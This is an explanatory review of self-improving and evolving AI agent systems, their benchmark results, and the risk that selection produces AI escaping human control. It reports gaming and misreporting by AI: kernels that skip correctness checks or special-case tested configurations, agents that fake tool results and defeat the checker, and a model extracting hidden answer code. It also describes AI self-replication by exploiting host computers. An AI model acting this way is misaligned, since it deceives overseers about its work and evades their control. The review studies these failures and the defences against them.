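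Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each. The family rate is 12/30, or 40%. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its children solve 7 of 10 each, so its family rate is 18/30, or 60%. B is the better choice of parent even though A solves more tasks itself. To choose, the system draws a plausible success rate at random for each family and picks the highest draw, so a family with few results can still be chosen.

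The system also tests agents on one task at a time instead of in large batches, which avoids running many tests on agents that look unpromising after a few. It creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. With α = 0.6 and 100 tests, N^α is about 15.8, so the system creates an agent if the archive holds 15 or fewer and otherwise runs another test.

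Wang and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, a search with constant access to the true family rates could implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate those rates, because they depend partly on descendants that don't exist yet.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not necessarily get better at changing its own code. HyperAgents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang, Bingchen Zhao and others, deals with this by giving each variant a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that edits the variant's code. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the meta-agent can also edit its own code, so the procedure for improvement can change too. This allows self-modification in tasks such as reviewing papers, grading proofs and designing rewards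 for robots, but the standard for success remains fixed.

### Learning from other branches

In all these systems, an agent that edits itself learns mostly from its own failures, so a useful discovery in one branch of the archive may never reach another. Biological species face a similar limit because they mostly inherit from their own ancestors, but programs can read one another's records.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parents at a time and gives both the pair's combined record of past edits, failed tasks and test results. Each parent then produces a child. To choose parents, the system scores each agent by multiplying its success rate by the square root of its novelty, which is its average distance from the four agents that solve the most similar sets of tasks. Two agents that each solve 10 tasks, eight of them in common, are 1 − 8/10 = 0.2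 apart. An agent with 50% success and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15, so it ranks above one with 60% success and a novelty of 0.04, which scores 0.12.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues built on the Huxley version, uses comparisons to diagnose faults. The usual edit responds to one failed task. A second kind compares the same agent's behaviour on two tasks, which can separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. A third compares agents from different lineages on the same task. If only one solved it, the unsuccessful agent studies the difference and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. The comparisons use existing records, so they need no extra tests.

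Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, extend the comparison to the whole population. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the variants together had solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent. In Yan and colleagues' system, Population-Centered Evolution, a model summarises how all the variants handled a task and which fixes they have already tried, and the parent's next edit starts from that summary.

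Each team compared its method with an earlier one, using the same models and starting agent for both.

| New method | Earlier method | SWE-bench Verified: new / earlier | Polyglot: new / earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | 71.0% / 56.7% | 88.3% / 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 78.3% / 73.3% | 93.2% / 77.9% |
| Population-Centered Evolution | Group-Evolving Agents | 72.1% / 68.9% | 96.7% / 90.8% |

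The scores are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different models and sets of tasks. Weng and colleagues also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 during each run, two-thirds of the way through on SWE-bench and halfway through on Polyglot. They made the same switch for both methods, so the comparison is fair, but their reported rise from 20.0% to 71.0% isn't all due to evolution.

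Mendel's gain on SWE-bench is three tasks out of 60. The gap on Polyglot is larger, but the score fell to 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison between lineages. Either change removed nearly all of the advantage over the Huxley version. The two kinds of comparison may depend on each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs. Their evolved scaffold did carry over better to unfamiliar tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley scaffold.

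Yan and colleagues have the best evidence that their method's advantage is repeatable. They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, and on both benchmarks their worst run had a higher search score than the best run of Group-Evolving Agents. Their method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. However, the nine-task gap that motivated the method probably overstates how much unused skill a population has. If 20 variants each have a 20% chance of solving a task, at least one will solve it about 99% of the time, even if none has learned anything special.

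### When the evaluator evolves too

All of these systems keep the evaluator fixed, which is a problem when no automatic test exists. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a scientific paper is good. A language model can act as reviewer, but the agents writing the papers may then learn to write whatever that particular reviewer accepts. In one of the smaller experiments by Iacob and colleagues, the search used the same reviewer throughout, and that reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to test the final writer.

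In the Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob and colleagues, June 2026, since revised), the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. Each variant contains several agents, such as a writer and a reviewer, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The search runs in epochs, which work as follows for paper writing.

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges every paper the writers produce during the epoch.
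2. Meanwhile, it tests the newer variants' reviewers on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the highest score on these human decisions takes over. A tie leaves the old one in place.
4. If the reviewer has changed, the system erases all scores that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers and any scores from other sources.

Without the erasure, a writer with many acceptances from a lenient reviewer could outrank a better writer that had faced only a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues switched off the erasure, the rankings hardly changed after a replacement and the search kept returning to the same variants. Judging everything again would take a lot of computation, so the system rejudges a variant only when it returns to it. The system also doubles the number of evaluations between checkpoints each time, and an epoch can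 end only at a checkpoint. Even repeating every earlier judgement at each checkpoint would therefore add less than twice the number of evaluations in the run.

### A cautious score

A reviewer that has judged only a few papers may have a high success rate by luck. The system therefore scores each reviewer with a low estimate of its true success rate. After S successes and F failures, the score is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. This distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far.

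For 9 successes in 10, the probability that the true rate is below x is 11x¹⁰ − 10x¹¹. This equals 0.05 when x is about 0.64, which is the score. For 80 successes in 100, the same method gives about 0.73. The second reviewer scores higher despite its lower success rate because there is more evidence for that rate. The system also uses this score to choose the best agent at the end.

If the system tested every candidate on all N labelled papers, each replacement would have to get at least one more paper right than the reviewer before it, so the reviewer could improve at most N times. This rules out slow decline but also limits progress. A reviewer that agreed with every human decision could improve no further by this measure, even if some of those decisions were wrong. Iacob and colleagues say that gains beyond the human labels must come from additional goals.

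### Better coders, but perhaps not because of better reviewers

The main coding test used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison system combined HyperAgents with the Huxley search and kept its evaluator fixed. At the model's low reasoning setting, the Red Queen agent solved 23 of the 28 tasks that neither search had used (82.1%), and the comparison agent solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. GPT-6 Astra with a simple standard scaffold averaged 68.8% at the same setting.

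Iacob and colleagues credit the evolving code reviewer, which gave the search a signal besides the tests, but their own records make this doubtful. The search found the winning coder after only three changes of reviewer, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last one accepted 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, but it took over long after the winner had appeared. Work on the reviewer may instead have improved code that the coder also used, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared code or both agents. Luck is also a plausible explanation, because each system was run only once and the difference was two tasks.

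On Polyglot, the Red Queen agent solved 71.7% of 166 unused tasks, compared with 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The search that produced the agent used fewer tokens.

The same framework can change the tasks instead of the evaluator between epochs, much as POET changed its terrains. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, first on open ground and then with a growing obstacle. The researchers then asked the evolved agents for reward functions that would teach jumping. All five runs with the changing task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five runs with the original task.

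### Papers that please a panel

To test paper writing, Iacob and colleagues had each system's best writer produce 100 papers, then submitted them to four AI reviewers. The table shows how many papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer evolved with a fixed reviewer | Writer evolved with changing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewing prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
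| Reviewer from the comparison search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The last reviewer came from the same search as the winning writer, but excluding that reviewer gives a similar result, 43.7% for the winning writer against 25.7% for its rival. Finding the winning writer, which scored 40.5% with all reviewers included, took about five times as many search tokens as finding its rival. However, another writer from the same run averaged 38.8% and took roughly as many tokens to find as the rival, so the extra tokens explain little of the gap.

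The new writer was clearly better at satisfying AI reviewers, including ones it had not evolved with. No person judged the papers, so we don't know whether it wrote better science. The AI reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the winning writer's papers and another accepting 86%.

In proof writing, the choice of graders changed which system scored higher. With a panel of three AI graders, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the grader that came from the prover's own search, the prover scored 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08.

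### Correcting a lenient reviewer

The reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate at which it accepted human-written ones. To counter this, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new score was

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is accuracy on papers that people accepted, p₋ is accuracy on papers that people rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers that the reviewer rejects. Suppose that a lenient reviewer has values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, which gives Q = 0.70. A stricter one with 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 scores about 0.79 and replaces it, although it agrees slightly less often with the human decisions.

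The selected reviewer was strict with all the papers, accepting 32% of the test papers written by people and 29% to 31% of the papers from the Red Queen writers. It agreed with the human decisions on 80% of the test papers, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. People had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so these figures imply that the selected reviewer rejected 19 of those 50 and accepted only one of the other 50.

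Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting the reviewer's bias towards AI-written text. But equal acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The new reviewer is still too lenient towards the AI-written papers if they were worse, and now too harsh if they were better. The experiment does show that a search can change a reviewer's leniency once people decide which direction is an improvement.

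### Has the improvement accelerated?

Researchers hope that self-modification will speed up progress, so that the same effort brings larger gains later in a run than at the start. Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that improved agents are better at making improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, letting agents edit themselves produced better results than having the first agent make every edit. It also raised the share of child agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. In a version where agents edited themselves but there was no archive, the share stayed at 32.5%, so self-editing helped only in combination with selection.

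Researchers built the Huxley-Gödel Machine because they found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. This counts against the Darwin version's assumption that a better programmer is also a better self-improver. Unless the two abilities are reliably linked, gains in skill may not build on one another.

The longest recent runs show no acceleration. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen search produced its best coder after about 587 million tokens, then used another 2.3 billion without finding one it ranked higher. The comparison search found its best coder after 429 million of about 2.5 billion tokens. A search can also stall because its agents have solved nearly all the tasks. Polyglot is close to that limit, with the best scores now above 95%, but the DeepSWE coders still had unsolved tasks.

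Group-Evolving Agents improved faster than the Darwin version in the middle and later stages. Weng and colleagues suggest that by then the archive held enough varied discoveries to combine. But the stronger Claude model also came into use late in the run, so the faster improvement doesn't show that the agents were getting better at improving themselves.

Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve, and they leave open whether a longer run would keep making progress. They suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model. None of the experiments with these systems did that. They tested how much a better scaffold can improve an agent's performance when the model is fixed, but not whether an agent that could also retrain its model would improve at an increasing rate.

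## How do evolving systems raise their scores without doing the task?

Selection depends only on the score, so a change that raises the score survives whether or not it does what the designer wanted. Variants can therefore succeed by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. If one edit in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, a search that tries 10,000 edits has a 63% chance of making at least one, and the resulting variant is then likely to become a parent in later rounds. Exploits also become more common relative to real improvements as a run goes on, because real improvements get harder to find while the flaw stays just as easy to exploit.

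Evaluator exploitation means raising the measured score without doing what the designers built the evaluator to measure. Random mutation can produce it without any intention to cheat. A variant can also get a misleadingly high score by luck, without exploiting the evaluator.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good variants, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task, and tests each one on 50 tasks. A single variant's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring variant will get about 50 + 3.2 × 7.1, or 73%. It would still average 50% on new tasks.

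Luck matters less as the test gets longer. With 500 tasks per variant, the best score would be only about 57%. Luck also matters less when variants share most of their code and tend to solve the same tasks, because there are fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

A longer test doesn't reduce the effect of an exploit. A program that bypasses a correctness check can pass 500 tasks as easily as 50, and repeating the test only confirms its score. Fresh tasks can reveal luck and can also reveal overfitting, as the private tests did for some programs in EvoTrace. But an exploit still works on fresh tasks if they go through the same faulty check.

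### Empty lists and organisms that played dead

Researchers in digital evolution knew about this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts of it. In one experiment, researchers used evolutionary search to repair a faulty sorting program, and the evaluator checked whether the output was in order. One variant passed by always returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

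Peter Krčah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored each creature by how high it lifted the block that had started closest to the ground. Very tall creatures evolved that somersaulted to swing that block into the air, without jumping.

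Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main population instead.

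The collection is no guide to how often evolving systems raise their scores without doing the task, because researchers contributed their most striking stories. It does show that these systems can exploit another flaw after one is fixed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The models then proposed faster versions. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its running time.

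The reported median speed-up was 1.34 times across all 250 tasks, and 1.52 times across the 186 where the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch. The publicity emphasised much larger speed-ups. Lange and colleagues claimed up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, and the company advertised 10 to 100 times for common operations.

Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups, and within days Sakana AI issued a correction. Halfacree (2025) quotes most of it in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator and promised revised results.

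The correction doesn't explain the memory exploit, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana AI used, describes a flaw that is probably similar. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier, correct answer. Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because kernels had reused PyTorch's answers.

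The same team published the closest thing to revised figures in September 2025, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the 250 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out flawed tasks. This was a new experiment that reported averages instead of medians, so it doesn't show how many of the February kernels were faulty.

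The team listed 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed, most of them because a language model judged the PyTorch version inefficient. On one such task, multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a correct kernel ran 51 times as fast as the wasteful reference program. A similar gain was among the headline results in February. Another task ended by applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to a list of one number. The result is always 1, so the kernel used 1 and ran about 124 times as fast. Both kernels did the task as written, unlike a kernel that skips the correctness check. Removing poor comparisons, as well as exploits, therefore lowered the average.

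### Fast only where someone is measuring

A search can also exploit an evaluator that measures everything accurately. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, evolved kernels for an Apple graphics processor on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 revised one kernel at a time for 10 to 15 rounds, and a revision replaced the current version only if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. No prompt suggested cheating, and the instructions called for kernels that also worked with other configurations. After each search, Gallego tested the final kernel on a configuration that the search had not used for selection.

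In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the configurations used for selection. In 16 of those searches (30%), it showed no comparable gain on the new configuration. The table shows some of the worst failures, with speeds relative to the original kernel.

| Task | Model | Configurations used for selection | New configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a cryptographic proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
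| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Multiplication in a binary number system | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Cryptographic lookup check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong answers |

In the cryptographic proof task, every configuration used for selection had polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote fast code for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for all other degrees. The new configuration had degree 3. Programmers often write special code for common cases, but this kernel was slower than the original at degree 3, which the instructions also required it to handle.

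Gallego's own classification of the 16 failures only partly supports his claim that the 30% is a true reflection of spontaneous gaming. Nine kernels were tuned to the specific configurations tested, and two more gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run. Three used a strategy that suited the test data but not the new data. The other two were legitimate improvements that had no room to show a gain because the original kernel was already close to the hardware's limit. On the other hand, four of the kernels that passed contained special code for the supposedly unseen configuration, which their task descriptions had revealed by mistake.

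The exact rate is uncertain because Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the searches, the one on the cryptographic proof task again produced a kernel that was slower on the new configuration, but with different code. The gain in binary multiplication did not recur.

### A test for invented tool use

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Claude model behind the agents sometimes wrote a tool call and a made-up result as plain text without running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* shows a log in which the model invented a successful run of software tests. The log was part of the model's input, so the agent later relied on the false result.

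Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 iterations to evolve agents without this fault. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log with no invented tool use. If it achieved that, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average across the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

One variant scored 1.67 without exploiting the test. Its ancestors had added better records of tool use, and the search had then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another variant reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem, so selecting the highest score would have picked the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues don't report what most variants did. Sakana AI says the search produced real solutions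 in many instances and exploits in some, but gives no counts.

### When the model that writes the edits cheats

A language model can work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas a random mutation can exploit one only by accident. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating, and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

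| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them reliable. It judged that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

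Models of this kind also serve as mutation operators. If one proposes exploits more often than random edits would, selection has more exploits to keep. METR didn't test the model inside an evolutionary search, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What helps, and where it stops helping

Telling a model not to cheat is easy but works poorly. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that such instructions did not consistently reduce cheating by kernel-writing agents. In one version of the system, flagged attempts rose from 50 to 95. In Gallego's cryptographic proof task, the instructions prohibited building the configuration's values into the kernel as constants. The winning kernel complied by reading the degree at run time, then switched to the fast section if the degree was 2.

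**Unseen test data** exposed the failures in Gallego's experiment, but the data must be hard to guess and stay secret. When he removed the accidental disclosures and repeated the searches, the special code that depended on them disappeared. One kernel's speed on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original's. Even when the data are secret, a model can know likely test values from published standards.

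Hidden tests also lose value if their results guide the search. Gallego gives a limit on the possible damage. Suppose that scores span a range B, the evaluator uses N randomly drawn test cases, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. With probability at least 1 − β, no variant's true score is more than r below its measured score, where

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N)).

If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new variant is better, k is 10. With three test cases and 95% confidence, the upper bound on score inflation, r, is then about 1.33B. This bound guarantees nothing, because two scores can never differ by more than B. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 test cases, or about 67,000 if the search gets three precise measurements in each round. Real inflation may be much smaller than r, because the formula has to cover the worst possible search.

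**Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's workspace**, as CORAL does, prevents an agent from rewriting the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues also found more exploits when agents could see the functions that checked for invented tool use, although they give no figures. But separating the evaluator doesn't fix a test that measures too little. In Gallego's experiment, the models couldn't control the evaluator, but the kernels could still detect the tested configurations because they needed values such as the problem size to run. The evaluator also has to run the code it receives, which can give agents another way to cheat. METR found that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits meant to reveal information about hidden tests.

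**Several independent checks** make it harder for a flaw in one of them to decide the result. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* describes a set of checks, including a comparison with the fastest speed the hardware allows. The checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts from each version of the system because those attempts gamed the test or only called existing PyTorch routines. Without the checks, the reported average speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. The hardware comparison alone caught few cases, since a false speed-up can still be within the hardware's limit.

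Extra measures help only if they cover what the exploit makes worse. All nine of Gallego's kernels that were tuned to the tested configurations gave correct answers on the new one, but eight were slower than the original, so only a speed test, not another correctness test, could show the problem. Language models can add another check, but they also make mistakes. In the follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer, Lange and colleagues tuned three models to detect compilation, memory and numerical errors, and their accuracy ranged from 73% to 82% on sets of 30 kernels.

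**Tests built from past failures** stop known exploits from working again. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports false speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, which occurred because the evaluator reused inputs and kernels could return stored answers. The team then added a rule to its evaluation. KernelGuard, a checker for kernel-writing competitions, adds such rules routinely. A language model looks for new exploits, and its most confident findings become fixed rules, according to *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*. The Red Queen Gödel Machine similarly rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. Such tests cover only failures already detected, and new ones can soon follow, as Ofria's organisms show.

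**Having people read the winning code** can catch exploits that no test anticipated. Sakana AI found the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploits by reading its record of code changes. Simple tools can reduce how much people have to read. In Gallego's experiment, a text search for code that tests configuration values flagged every winner with an explicit special case. But some faults are almost impossible to see in the code. The binary multiplication kernel had no special case. It became slow because the new configuration used one routine 15 times per thread instead of three, which exhausted the chip's fastest memory. One of the kernels that gave wrong answers contained a constant of about 8.6 billion that was off by 5.

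Reviewing code takes time, and people don't always do it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people set the rules of the evaluation but never reviewed the kernels' code. Even when people do review the code, a search that discards every exploit they notice can end up keeping the ones they miss. METR similarly says that a sharp drop in language models' visible misbehaviour could be a reason for more worry, because future models may have learned to avoid detection.

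## Could competition select for AI systems that escape human control?

A program that exploits its evaluator gains more descendants, but the search still makes the copies, and the people running the search can switch it off. To escape human control, a system would have to keep spreading after people had decided to stop it. Whether competition could produce such a system depends on three abilities that people often treat as one when they discuss self-improving AI.

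### Editing, competing and copying

An AI agent can have any one of three abilities without the other two: editing its own code, competing against rivals under selection, and copying itself without permission. Copying without permission means setting up working copies on computers where nobody has authorised them. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* distinguishes self-improvement from replication, and argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to copy themselves with no human help and keep getting better at it.

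Experiments have combined some of these abilities. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code and compete on test scores, but the surrounding search algorithm selects which agents to copy. In Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory, and parasites soon evolved, but the changes came from random errors, and Ray had designed the world for copying. The soups of random bytes come closest to combining all three abilities, because their programs rewrite themselves and each other, and the best copiers spread. But copying is allowed in these soups, and the 64-byte programs can't act outside them.

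The evidence of unauthorised copying comes from separate tests of AI systems. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also reached real systems outside the tests, but that behaviour had not evolved through copying and selection over generations either.

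Copies of an AI system can evolve by selection only if they differ, their own copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how well they spread. If every copy is exact, all the copies behave alike, so selection can't favor any of them.

### Natural selection without an escape

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet these conditions. The biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), thinks they already do. Developers can copy models, the models differ in design and training data, and people are more likely to reuse and refine the ones that perform well.

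Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. The word needn't imply feelings or plans. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. These systems sell better, so companies build more of them, and people understand less about the technology they rely on. Humans can lose control this way without anyone intending it and without the AI breaking any rule.

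This version of the argument therefore applies even if people make and authorise every copy, because competition limits their choices. A company that refuses to use a powerful but opaque system may lose business to one that accepts it. The *Overview* extrapolates from the growing automation of work to an ecosystem of competing AI systems that people may find hard to control in the long run.

### What a 5% advantage can do

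A trait doesn't need a large advantage to become common. Suppose that 1% of a large population carries a trait that raises copying by 5% per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation:

p(t)/(1 − p(t)) = (1/99) × 1.05ᵗ,

where p(t) is the share of carriers after t generations. The carriers make up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1, which happens when t = ln 99/ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. Another 94 generations take them from 50% to 99%.

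How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. Ninety-four generations take 47 years if each is a new commercial model released every six months, but less than four days if each is a program that copies itself every hour. The calculation also assumes that the trait has already reached 1% of the population. A trait that starts with a single carrier may die out by chance. In a standard model where the number of copies each carrier makes varies randomly around an average of 1.05, this happens about nine times in ten.

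Developers can reverse the trend if they recognise the trait. If they discard 5% of the carriers in each generation, the growth factor falls to 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the trait slowly becomes rarer. If they discard only 2.5%, the factor is about 1.024, and the trait still reaches 50%, after about 196 generations instead of 94. Whether selection favours systems that escape control therefore depends on who does the selecting and what they can detect.

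### Breeding and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry set out their main argument in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and the variants that spread best become the most common.

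The three researchers consider ecosystems much more dangerous. They say that selfish replication there "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Tierra fits this description well, but the experiments by Jha and colleagues fit it less well because programs that stole energy usually stayed rare. Uncontrolled evolution may not always favour every form of cheating, but it selects for traits that help copying, whether or not they serve anyone else's interests.

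A system doesn't have to be more intelligent than its victims to harm them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The researchers therefore expect that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. The announcement also claims that any efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. That conclusion holds only if the system keeps growing despite every attempt to stop it, which the rabies example doesn't show.

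They also expect AI evolution to be faster than biological evolution. Bacteria can acquire ready-made resistance genes from other species, and a language model could similarly search public code for a function that helps it spread. An AI system could also pass on what it learned during use, whereas animals pass on few of the skills they acquire in life.

Breeding has its own risks. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and wheat for large grains, and neither trait helps the organism evade control. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control. The researchers also argue that developers of complex systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Developers would need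 about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more if the system behaves differently during tests.

### Is AI domesticated?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as people direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, because companies choose which systems to develop further and can select for obedience and against aggression, even in a ruthless market. They accept that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

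The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to classify present systems. The PNAS paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, since it explores freely and improves its own coding ability. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls it breeding, because researchers chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents reproduce. He is right that the researchers control copying, but an agent can pass the breeder's test without having the trait the breeder wants, as the invented tool results showed.

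Asking who controls copying gives less clear answers elsewhere.

| | What decides which variants spread | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on tests that researchers chose | The researchers |
| Commercial model on a company's servers | The company's decisions and its customers' demand | The company |
| Model that anyone can download | The choices of many users and developers | Each user, but only on their own computers |
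| Tierra | How well programs copy themselves in shared memory | Whoever runs the computer |
| Agent that copies itself across networks | How well it finds and keeps computers to run on | Each computer's owner, if they notice it |

The second column shows whether selection resembles breeding or an ecosystem, and the third shows whether anyone can end it. Choosing what survives and being able to end the process don't always go together. Nobody chose Tierra's parasites, but Ray could stop them by ending the run. People choose which downloadable models to use, but no single person can withdraw a model once others have it.

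The two sides disagree most directly about downloadable models. The PNAS paper objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas many users can copy and change open models, and some will select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops and dogs, and that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. This is a good answer to the claim that open models already evolve blindly, but it is less reassuring about control, because one careless or malicious breeder could release a system that copies itself.

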